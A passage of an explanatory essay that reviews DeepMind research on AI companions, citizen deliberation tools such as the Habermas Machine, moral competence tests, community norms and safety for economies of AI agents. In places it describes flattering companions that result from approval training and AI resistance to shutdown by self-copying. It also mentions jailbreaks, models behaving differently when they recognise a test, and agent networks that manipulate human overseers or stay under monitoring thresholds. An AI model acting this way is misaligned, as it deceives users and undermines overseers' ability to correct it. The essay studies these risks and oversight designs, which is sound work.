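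The evidence of lasting harm is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which chatbots sometimes contributed to addiction, depression and anxiety, but also research in which users said that a companion eased their loneliness or helped them through suicidal thoughts. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to an AI system, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Most experiments on how people interact with computers last a single session, so they provide little evidence about what happens over months. For the same reason, studies of political persuasion that use a single exchange may underestimate the influence of a trusted companion.

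An AI companion that clings to its user also undermines corrigibility, because the user may not be able to bring herself to delete it, even if the delete button works. Safety researchers usually worry instead about technical resistance to shutdown, such as a system copying itself to another computer.

Social reward hacking can arise without anyone planning it, since training an AI for approval tends to make it flatter users. Kirk and colleagues think this unplanned form may be the most worrying, because neither side notices it. They also warn of "dark AI" that companies deliberately design to exploit users for profit or political ends.

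### How far an assistant should protect users from themselves

Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a single person, drawing on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and connection with others. A student may want a finished translation tonight but also want to speak French next year. An assistant could serve the later wish by making her attempt the translation first. Someone who takes more and more advice from an assistant may find it hard to say which of his opinions are still his own. Kirk and colleagues concede that nobody has a reliable test for separating legitimate from undue influence. A companion that never gets tired or offended may comfort a lonely person while leaving him less able to put up with people who do get tired or offended.

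An assistant that withholds a translation for the student's own good is open to the charge of paternalism, since its reasoning is a little like that of the AI city planner in the safety paper. Kirk and colleagues would have the assistant encourage a change in behaviour by sound argument, and only if the user seeks this. A student who has asked for help in learning French therefore has little reason to object when the assistant makes her practise. But a user will not ask for advice if months of flattery have persuaded her that she needs none. The condition is meant to protect her autonomy, which the assistant may already have damaged. Gabriel seems to have moved towards leaving the decision to users. According to Huxiu, he once opposed making AI very human-like, but later accepted that people may choose which risks to take.

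*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* shifts part of the responsibility from the user to the company. It points out that a relationship with an AI system always involves at least one third party, the developer, whose goals may differ from the user's. In 2023 Replika added safeguards against erotic role play and changed the underlying model. Users were reportedly devastated, and one compared the change to a lobotomy. This was the kind of correction that corrigibility is meant to allow, but it hurt users attached to the earlier version. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that developers owe such users a duty of care, and that they should explain how long a service will last and let people take their data elsewhere.

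The comment calls for alignment research to cover users' well-being and society's norms as well as the intentions of users and developers. It suggests starting with the rule that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user. This rule would stop the assistant from opening phone accounts under false names. It would do little about flattery, which is legal for people, and it leaves gaps where the law is unclear. For example, an anxious user who describes her symptoms might benefit from general health information but be harmed by a diagnosis from the assistant, which cannot see what a doctor would see.

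Gabriel and colleagues also propose permission systems for consequential actions, an industry-wide scheme for reporting incidents, and perhaps agents that monitor other agents. Their most useful proposal for companionship is to run long-term randomised trials. A company could randomly assign thousands of willing users to a frank or a flattering version of the same companion and compare the groups after six months. Since users would not choose their version, any difference in loneliness between the groups would be unlikely to come from differences in the kind of people who prefer flattery. The trial's designers would still have to decide beforehand whether to measure success by loneliness, enjoyment or the users' own judgement of the companion. The users' judgement may be the least reliable of these measures, because six months of flattery could influence it.

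## Experiments on how people might choose principles for AI

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and six colleagues turned Rawls's veil of ignorance into an experiment to find out which principles people would choose for AI. Google DeepMind teams have since tried two other methods, discussion groups and an AI mediator, to find out what people can agree on or would ask for.

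### Choosing a principle without knowing whom it will help

Participants harvested trees online in groups of four, with an AI assistant to help. Each member had a separate field, and some fields were much denser than others. Participants expected a bonus for every tree harvested in their own field. The other three members were computer programs, but in four of the five studies the researchers told participants that the others were people.

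Each participant chose a principle for the assistant. Under the prioritarian principle, the assistant collected trees for the players who started worst off. Under the maximising principle, it collected as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose either before learning which field was theirs (behind the veil) or afterwards.

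Suppose the assistant could add 8 trees to the poorest field or 20 to the richest. Someone who doesn't know her field gains 2 trees on average from the first option and 5 from the second. If she cares only about her average bonus, she should choose to maximise, and the economist John Harsanyi predicted that people behind a veil would do so. Rawls predicted that they would protect the worst-off.

The results support Rawls's view. The researchers recruited 2,508 UK residents and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. In the first study, the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. That study had only 239 recruits, however, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, each with about 890 recruits, gave odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2, which are probably more accurate. If half of the people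 who knew their field chose the prioritarian principle, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did.

After the harvest, the researchers gave everyone a new field and asked which principle they would want for another round. Some people now stood to lose from their earlier choice. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil kept it even though it would no longer help them, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. About 30% kept the maximising principle, whether or not they had known their field. This is encouraging for anyone who wants stable principles, but the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping a principle.

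Weidinger and colleagues found little sign that people choose to protect the worst-off out of caution rather than fairness. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil and political orientation for even less, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51%. But people explained their choices afterwards, and they may have described helping the poorest player as fair whatever their motive. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were bots, to whom they had no obligation to be fair, but the veil still made them more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. Perhaps they applied fairness out of habit, or perhaps caution matters more than the questionnaires suggest.

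In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only bar charts of the outcomes. The veil then had no significant effect on people's choices. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a description in words to reason morally about principles. The original phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have influenced people's choices. If a developer used this method to choose real rules, whoever wrote the options could influence the result.

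The experimental veil also hid much less than Rawls's. Participants did not know their field, but they knew their religion, their politics and their moral beliefs. The studies therefore show that a veil can weaken self-interest, but provide less evidence about how to settle disagreements over values. Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Earlier experiments on the distribution of wealth found support for mixed principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering these and equal shares in future studies, and call for studies in other cultures.

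### Rules from community discussions

Participants in the harvesting game chose between principles that researchers had written. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) instead developed rules from people's reactions to chatbot conversations. They recruited 44 people from four groups that have faced discrimination in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each group held two 90-minute video discussions between December 2022 and March 2023.

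Experts on hate speech first listed harmful themes relevant to each group. The researchers then used one chatbot to provoke another into conversations on these themes, and picked examples that were neither plainly toxic nor plainly harmless. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed their reasons with a moderator, and rated the replies again. Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into rules, and outside experts checked that the rules matched the comments.

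In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot replies that the user is probably eligible. When the user mentions having worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot says the user no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant would have preferred the chatbot to admit that it could not tell and direct the user to someone who could. Participants in three of the groups complained about unfounded assumptions, which led to a rule that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions that the user has not stated.

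The final set has 38 rules. Bergman and colleagues compared it with the rules that developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. The table shows the share of each set that falls under five of their ten categories. "Humble" rules tell the chatbot to allow for uncertainty and avoid assumptions.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
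|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |

Bergman and colleagues take the gap between the community rules and developers' rules as a sign that developers' rules reflect developers' own concerns, but the study's method probably explains part of it. Because the researchers had removed the most toxic conversations, participants had little reason to ask for a ban on threats or advice about weapons. The community rules also don't mention human rights or AI systems that seek power, but the conversations were about offensive speech and didn't prompt participants to raise either subject. The demand for impartiality is better evidence for their view, because it came up in all the groups and developers had largely overlooked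 it.

STELA gave participants less power than its aims might suggest. They did not write the rules or have to agree on them, and 11 people cannot speak for all African Americans. A separate expert review found tensions between what participants wanted and legal or human rights standards, but the researchers kept this review out of the published rules. Bergman and colleagues think experts may sometimes have to overrule the public, since people's preferences are not always ethical. That is reasonable, but someone must then decide when experts may do so. Discussion can reveal concerns that a developer has missed, but the developer still has to decide how much weight each one deserves.

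### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

In STELA, researchers turned people's comments into rules by hand. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses language models to turn individual opinions into a group statement. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

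Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing whether an AI assistant should let parents see what their teenage children ask it. Each privately writes a short opinion. Ana thinks teenagers have a right to privacy. Ben fears teenagers will stop asking about frightening things if their parents can read the conversation. Chloe thinks parents cannot protect their children without knowing what is going on.

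A language model reads the three opinions and drafts candidate statements. The actual system drafts 16, but four are enough here:

- **A:** The assistant should keep everything private.
- **B:** It should keep questions private unless a child is in serious danger.
- **C:** It should send parents a weekly list of topics.
- **D:** It should let parents read everything.

A reward model then predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements, based on what that person wrote. An ordinary reward model doesn't make a separate prediction for each person. Suppose this model predicts that Ana and Ben would both rank the statements A, B, C, D, and that Chloe would rank them D, C, B, A.

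The system then uses these predictions to simulate an election under the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Statement A beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins. If the majorities had formed a cycle, as they did over school places, the method would have compared chains of victories by the narrowest victory in each. The method also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

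The system repeats this process to produce a few winning statements, which the participants rank themselves. The same voting rule then picks the group's first statement, and all three participants write private critiques of it. If the statement is A, Chloe might object that parents must be told if a child plans to run away, and Ana might concede that she had not thought about emergencies. The language model drafts new candidates from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques. After another round of predicted rankings and voting, something like B may win. The participants then choose between the first statement and the revised one.

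### What the mediation experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on more than 5,000 UK residents, usually in groups of five. The questions were about social and political issues, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, so choosing principles for AI would be a new use for the system.

In each of 75 groups, one person acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement, with the promise of a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view or summarising opinions fairly.

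The comparison shows that the system can outperform amateurs. The mediators had some training but were not professionals. *Habermas Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that they came from the same pool as the other participants.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. After three rounds of mediation, the average score rose by about 8 points. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement converged about as much as those using the system, so the benefit may come from private mediation, whether by a person or the system.

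A system that rewards agreement could easily ignore minorities. The researchers compared the wording of opinions and statements, and estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, the same as the minority's average share of the group. Critiques raised this to 36% in the revised statements. But people's own opinions tended to shift toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

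The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and economic status. They met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements from the system explained these results. However, participants did not hear from experts, as they would in most citizens' assemblies, and the system does not check facts, so its statements may repeat a mistaken belief that everyone in a group shares.

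### Whether agreement is the right goal

In the first round of the example, statement A wins although Chloe likes it least. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues measured minorities' influence as an average over many groups, so their result doesn't guarantee that Chloe has any influence in hers.

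Chooi and colleagues propose a rule called the proportional veto core, which makes it easier for larger groups to block a statement. Chloe is a third of the group, so she can block a statement if she prefers more than two thirds of the alternatives to it. She prefers three of the four (75%) to A, so she can block A. Ana and Ben together are two thirds of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than one third of the alternatives to it. They both prefer A and B, half of the alternatives, to C and D, so they can block C and D. Nobody can block B, so only B is left.

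The strength of this protection depends on which statements the language model tends to write, because a minority's power to block a statement depends on the share of possible statements that the minority prefers. Chooi and colleagues say that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They tested their ideas only on preferences simulated with ChatGPT. In those tests, the Schulze method could pick polarising statements. A language model that wrote its own common-ground statements did well, unless it was poorly matched to the population.

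Other critics doubt that agreement should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not regard consensus as the purpose of deliberation, so optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

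Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it fairly records their disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) develops this idea by suggesting that a statement might set out what a group agrees on and leave the rest as an agenda for later discussion. This would suit a citizens' assembly but be less useful to an AI developer, because an assistant has to either show Chloe her son's questions or keep them private, even if the group hasn't agreed on which it should do.

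Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe agreed on everything, their statement would have no authority over other families. No teenager took part, although teenagers have the most at stake. The real experiments have the same problem. Their participants were mostly recruited online in one country, and nobody had appointed them to decide for others. Their agreement shows that people with different opinions can accept the same text. To make that text a legitimate rule for AI, a developer would also have to show that the people affected by it were fairly represented and could contest the result.

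No independent team seems to have repeated the trials with human groups. More recent work has tried to include more people. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediators save effort for the organisers but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Each representative would need to predict how the person's opinion would change after they heard the others, and the Habermas Machine experiments suggest that opinions often change.

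### Whether developers have used these procedures

As far as is publicly known, no developer has used the veil of ignorance, STELA or the Habermas Machine to set the rules of a deployed model, including Gemini. Tessler and colleagues discuss practical use only as a possibility. Bergman and colleagues do not specify how the people who rate a model's answers would apply the community rules. Under one rule, for example, the chatbot should give several perspectives on political issues but note when one side has a much stronger factual basis. Raters could easily disagree about when that is the case.

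Developers have often chosen their principles much less formally. Schwerzmann and Campolo quote a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers said they chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the formula with small changes. Even a modest experiment can better justify the chosen principles to someone who dislikes them.

### Testing whether a model acts for the right reasons

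If a developer trained a model to follow a principle from one of these procedures, such as helping the worst-off, the model might give the right answers in every test without responding to anyone's disadvantage. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations).

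The harvesting game illustrates the difference between performance and competence. Suppose the descriptions used in training always listed the poorest field first. A model that had learned to help whichever field came first would score 100% on a test with the same layout, despite having no competence at identifying the poorest field. With the four fields in random order, it would be right only about 25% of the time.

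Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. For the harvesting assistant, an adversarial test could change details that should not matter, such as the players' names or the order of the fields, and check that the model still helps the same player. A confirmatory test could move trees from one field to another so that a different player becomes the worst-off, and check that the model now helps that player. Researchers could then test whether the model applies the principle in an unfamiliar setting, such as a hospital with too few beds. Passing all of these tests would be fairly good evidence that the model responds to disadvantage, although it might still behave differently if it could recognise a test.

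The distinction matters most where nobody can test every case in advance. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author May works, gives the example of allocating organ transplants and quotes the paper's claim that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". There is reason to doubt that current models would pass a test of competence, since *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes their moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent, especially when values conflict.

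Researchers could also examine the reasons a model gives. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar want tests to assess the quality of a model's reasoning, not just its verdict. This would expose a model that reached the right answer with a bad argument. Good reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can write a good justification for an answer it produced for some other reason. Participants in the harvesting studies may have done the same when they explained their choices. Changing the facts and seeing whether the answer changes is a better check on what drives the decision.

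All these tests depend on a prior judgement about which considerations are relevant. Haas and colleagues note that moral decisions can depend on many moral and non-moral considerations that vary with context, and that people in different places hold different moral views. In the third harvesting study, participants steered a figure around their field, so their harvest depended on effort and skill as well as luck. Someone with a dense field could finish last and feel like the most disadvantaged player, but the prioritarian assistant still helped only those who had started with sparse fields. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether disadvantage means a poor start or a poor result, and the developer would have to decide which before marking the model's answers.

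## DeepMind research on societies of people and AI agents

Joel Leibo, Nenad Tomašev and their colleagues at Google DeepMind start from societies in which many people and AI agents interact, whereas a harvesting assistant that helps the worst-off player is a single system with a single task. Leibo studies how assistants can fit into communities that disagree about values, and Tomašev studies what could happen when large numbers of AI agents trade and work together. Much of this research concerns the structural risks that Shah and colleagues set aside.

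### Appropriateness and the norms of a setting

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses a story from the philosopher Peter Railton to illustrate appropriateness, the sense of what one should and shouldn't do in a particular setting. A traveller, Martha, spends the night at an old college friend's home. She takes food from the fridge without asking, but when she wants something to read in bed, she chooses short stories over her friend's diaries, even though the diaries would interest her more and nobody is likely to catch her. If Martha were stranded in Tokyo, she would hesitate even to phone a friend there, because she wouldn't know how he or his partner might take it.

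In Leibo and colleagues' theory, a norm exists when people customarily approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws, but not others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Norms vary with the setting, their content is often arbitrary, and people mostly follow them without thinking. Norms can change fast, as the one on smoking in public did. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a person chooses what to do much as a language model continues a text, by continuing the pattern of the situation so far. They offer this as a useful model of human behaviour and do not claim it describes how people "really are".

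Leibo and colleagues think appropriateness is a better guide for AI than alignment, which they see as dating from a time when researchers expected powerful AI to be much harder to understand. In 2016, safety researchers worried that a cleaning robot would throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody could write a reward that covered every such case. A language model can already infer that a phone probably belongs to someone. Leibo and colleagues think current systems instead fail by not keeping to their assigned role, as when a user talks a chatbot out of its rules (a "jailbreak").

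This conflicts with earlier work by Shah. In 2022 he and others described goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs in new situations. Some researchers explain jailbreaks this way. Leibo and colleagues call this "a very complicated way to explain something very simple", since one can just say that the chatbot broke a norm. Their description is simpler, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot broke the norm or help anyone predict when it will happen again. It is also little use against a system that behaves perfectly until it can do serious damage.

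### The argument against convergence on one set of values

Some alignment researchers hope that people's values would agree under ideal conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up closer together. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the assumption behind this hope the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would settle on a single set of beliefs and values. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt rather than to seeing some deep truth more clearly.

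Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians can build a consistent geometry with or without that assumption, and which geometry is useful depends on whether the surface is flat or curved. Leibo and colleagues think researchers can likewise build an account of AI safety without assuming convergence, and that this account would suit actual societies better.

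Their main evidence is that many disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. People disagree, for example, about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, or rewards for effort. They also disagree about what makes an argument convincing. A scientist may want a repeatable test while a religious community looks to a sacred text, so the two may not agree on how to settle their dispute. People also cannot easily tell which of their moral rules other cultures share, because breaking a local rule can feel as wrong as breaking a universal one.

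This evidence doesn't refute the axiom, because nobody has ever had unlimited time and perfect information, and a believer in convergence can always say that people haven't talked for long enough. But developers have to release assistants to people as they are now, so it is safer to assume that disagreement will last. Leibo and colleagues weaken their case by also refusing to assume convergence on matters of fact. Their proposal needs only the more modest distinction they draw later, between disputes that better information might resolve and disputes rooted in incompatible values.

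Gabriel also starts from reasonable pluralism, but he differs from Leibo's group on what counts as a solution. He wants principles that people with different values could all accept as fair. Leibo and colleagues want courts, customs and habits of compromise that keep conflict under control. They say such arrangements can be stable because people consider them legitimate, but also because of state power, self-interest or inertia. If a family obeys a rule it considers unfair only because it has no choice, the rule fails by Gabriel's standard but may still work well for social stability.

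The quilt paper also bears on the safety paper's decision to concentrate on severe harm. Almost everyone wants to prevent human extinction, but Leibo and colleagues argue that people stop agreeing once someone turns this goal into a plan, because they then have to decide which sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them. Each country or company also has a reason to leave the sacrifices to others. The safety paper's narrow aim probably reduces disagreement about the goal much more than disagreement about how to achieve it.

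The quilt paper appeared in May 2025, a month after the safety paper, and does not cite it. Sébastien Krier is an author of both. The quilt paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of Google DeepMind as a whole or of its safety researchers.

### One assistant in two communities

The 2024 paper mentions a comedy-writing assistant that developers adapt for a religiously conservative country and for a liberal one. Suppose a best man in each country asks for a funny wedding toast, and both couples lived together for three years before marrying. A joke about the couple's first flat would amuse guests in the liberal country but might humiliate the bride's parents in the conservative one. Without information about the country, the assistant has to leave the joke out of both toasts. Leibo and colleagues think this lack of context is why chatbots so often sound like a company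 helpline.

They make four proposals, which would work as follows in this example:

- **Contextual grounding.** The assistant receives information about its surroundings, such as the country, the occasion and who will be listening.
- **Community customisation.** Each community adapts its own copy of a shared model. It can write rules, such as "no jokes about couples living together", or train the copy on toasts that its members liked.
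- **Continual adaptation.** The assistant keeps learning from approval and disapproval. If conservative users stop objecting to such jokes, it starts to offer them.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, app makers, the company behind the shared model and governments each control part of the assistant's behaviour. If the law forbids defamation, for example, both copies refuse to call the groom's boss a thief.

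Users can deliberately teach an assistant bad behavior, as a group did in 2016 when they taught Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, to produce offensive language. Leibo and colleagues suggest checking whose feedback is trustworthy and testing a new norm before the assistant acts on it. An assistant may also get too little feedback. In a web forum, for example, everyone benefits from a well-trained assistant, but each member would rather leave correcting it to someone else.

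Contextual grounding also requires personal information. An assistant could write a better toast if it knew the guests' ages and religion, but it might then learn to discriminate or reveal private details. Leibo and colleagues point out that if users could choose among many specialised apps, their choice would supply some of this context without data collection, because a user who opens a conservative community's app has already shown which norms to apply.

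### When local norms are unjust

Suppose a woman in the conservative country asks the assistant to write a toast for her brother's wedding to another man. Most users of the app disapprove of such weddings, so the assistant has learned to refuse. She could fairly object that the developer has built its users' prejudice into the assistant.

Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate behaviour is not always good. They note that many societies once considered slavery appropriate, and that a norm against talking politics can protect an unpopular dictatorship by hiding how unpopular it is. They reply that unjust norms can change. Rosa Parks, for example, broke a norm in public to weaken it. Many people may also dislike a norm privately but say nothing because they fear disapproval, and once a few abandon it, others can follow quickly.

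They also place limits on local norms. In the quilt paper, communities may customise their assistants only within "broader societal constraints", some of which can be imposed by force. One of its examples is the US federal government's enforcement of desegregation after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The woman could also switch to another app, although Leibo and colleagues admit that people with close ties to a community may give up a lot by leaving.

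They answer the charge of relativism by saying that researchers can rigorously study which institutions let people live together even if norms differ from place to place. That is true, but it explains how people cope with an unjust norm without giving a reason to reject it. Their assistant might even slow change. If it also refused to help the woman write to the local newspaper, others who privately agreed with her would be less likely to find out that they were not alone.

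Supporters of the proposal can reply that a single standard set by one company for the whole world would be worse, because its mistakes would affect everyone at once. This is a good argument for variety, and it also addresses the concern about value lock-in in the safety paper. But someone still has to decide what the shared limits are and whether the refusal to write the toast falls within them. The 2024 paper considers an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and asks whether the company behind the model should stop it. Leibo and colleagues say there is no single answer and suggest involving the public in drafting a policy.

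### Economies of AI agents

Assistants from different communities will also have to deal with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two assistants trying to book the same accommodation for the same date, one for a user who cares about the beach and the other for a user who cares about public transport. One assistant could give way in return for a payment in a virtual currency, which it could then spend on something that matters more to its user. Gabriel and Leibo are co-authors of the paper.

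Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of digital markets in which AI agents trade. People may design such an economy deliberately, or it may emerge by itself. Its permeability is the degree to which events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa. The researchers expect that, unless something changes, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

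One danger is a crash that spreads too fast for people to stop. Automated trading programs are thought to have caused the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden and severe fall in the stock market. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a similar collapse among AI agents could spill over into the wider economy. No company or government controls permeability alone, since it results from many separate decisions to connect agents to real markets. This closely matches the safety paper's definition of a structural risk.

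Another danger is inequality. Preliminary studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. The gain from each deal may be small, but assistants could negotiate all day. If a better assistant saved 50 cents more than an ordinary one in each of 20 negotiations a day, its user would be €3,650 better off after a year.

The proposed remedies include auctions for dividing resources fairly, digital credentials that let agents prove who they are, and "mission economies" that direct many agents towards a common social goal. A separate currency for agents could also help contain a crash. These tools still depend on judgements about fairness. An auction, for example, would work whether users could buy as much of the currency as they liked or all received the same amount. The richer traveller would tend to get the hotel by the beach under the first rule, while the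 result under the second would depend more on how much each person wanted it.

### How general intelligence might emerge from many agents

Most safety methods assume that AGI will be a single system that its developer can test and train. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI might instead first appear as a "patchwork" of linked agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C to extract the revenue figures, and agent D to write and run code that analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. With enough agents and a wide enough range of skills, such a network might be able to do almost anything a person can.

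One reason to expect this is that the most capable models are expensive, so businesses use cheaper specialised ones where they are good enough. Shared technical standards already let agents find and use one another's skills. Agents can also exchange information much faster than people, which makes large groups easier to coordinate.

Another reason was that single agents had serious weaknesses. According to the 2025 paper, most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures this, estimated that one model could handle tasks of 16 hours or more. Single agents therefore need less help from others than they did, which weakens this part of the argument. The argument from cost still applies, because a model capable of every task may be too expensive to use for all of them.

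A network could reach this point without anyone noticing, because no developer would be testing it as a whole. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better program for dividing up tasks. A sudden change would be hard to reconcile with the safety paper's assumption of approximate continuity, because one new coordinating program might take little effort and still bring out abilities scattered across thousands of existing agents. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs while the agents set the goals.

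### Market rules, reputation and oversight

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. They expect each layer to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch what it misses. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. But if all four layers missed the same events, one in ten would still get through. Shared failures are a real concern here because several layers use AI systems to judge or monitor other AI systems, and systems built on similar models could share blind spots.

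Under the market rules, every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legally identified owner. Agents would build reputations, and the market would quickly shut out any that broke trust. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would also pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose an agent can gain €200 by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught. With a €1,000 deposit, its expected loss is only €100, so cheating is still profitable. Removing the incentive would take a deposit of more than €2,000.

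Other rules would make agents pay for the harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee, because the text would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading if activity rose dangerously fast. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, though they concede that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

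Each agent would still have to be aligned and allow authorised people to stop it. But stopping one agent might achieve little if it had already passed parts of its task to others, so the system would have to track those agents too. Monitors would look for groups of agents that were becoming unusually capable and closely connected. Some warning thresholds would be kept secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Human overseers would be able to intervene, but the paper warns that a capable network could manipulate them or give them more decisions than they could check.

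Regulation would cover harm that no single agent was responsible for. The paper suggests treating a group of agents somewhat like a company, which the law can hold liable as a whole. It also calls for insurance, international standards and limits on how much power or computing capacity any one group can accumulate.

### What this adds to the safety paper

*Distributional AGI Safety* cites the safety paper as an example of work on monitoring for dangerous capabilities, and Krier is an author of both. It extends the earlier programme by including safety work on individual agents as one of its four layers. It also shows that the line between two of the safety paper's risk areas, misalignment and structural risk, can be unclear. If a network of agents came to pursue a harmful goal of its own, as a company can pursue a policy that no employee chose, one could call the network a single misaligned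 system, but if the same harm resulted from thousands of separate decisions, it would be structural. An observer might find it hard to tell which had happened.

The proposals address some of the structural risks listed in the safety paper, mainly the gradual loss of human control over the economy and, to some extent, inequality. They offer little to people whose AI companions have replaced their friends, and do not consider how people should treat AI systems that might be conscious.

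They also don't tell developers which values to choose. The market is supposed to reward agents for meeting "pre-defined normative and safety objectives", so someone has to define those objectives first. The paper also warns that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture the institutions that enforce the rules. Whoever did so could change what the market rewards, and well-behaved agents would then follow the new incentives.

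*Distributional AGI Safety* reports no experiments and says that many of its measures still need development. The evidence for some of the dangers is stronger than the evidence for the remedies. For example, the paper cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, so checking their messages would not have revealed this. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) incorporates the patchwork hypothesis into a wider plan for governing economies of AI agents. It argues that checking each agent does not ensure the safety of the whole system, and proposes adding market incentives for safety and ways to detect early AGI. It also aims to keep certification from putting agents that follow the rules at a disadvantage.

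## Where the safety and ethics research meet

If research on values affects what Google DeepMind trains its models to do, its safety and ethics papers should share authors and cite each other, and Gemini's rules should reflect the research. The papers share some authors but rarely cite each other. The research's influence on Gemini is the hardest to judge, because Google publishes the model's rules without naming who wrote them.

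### Shared authors

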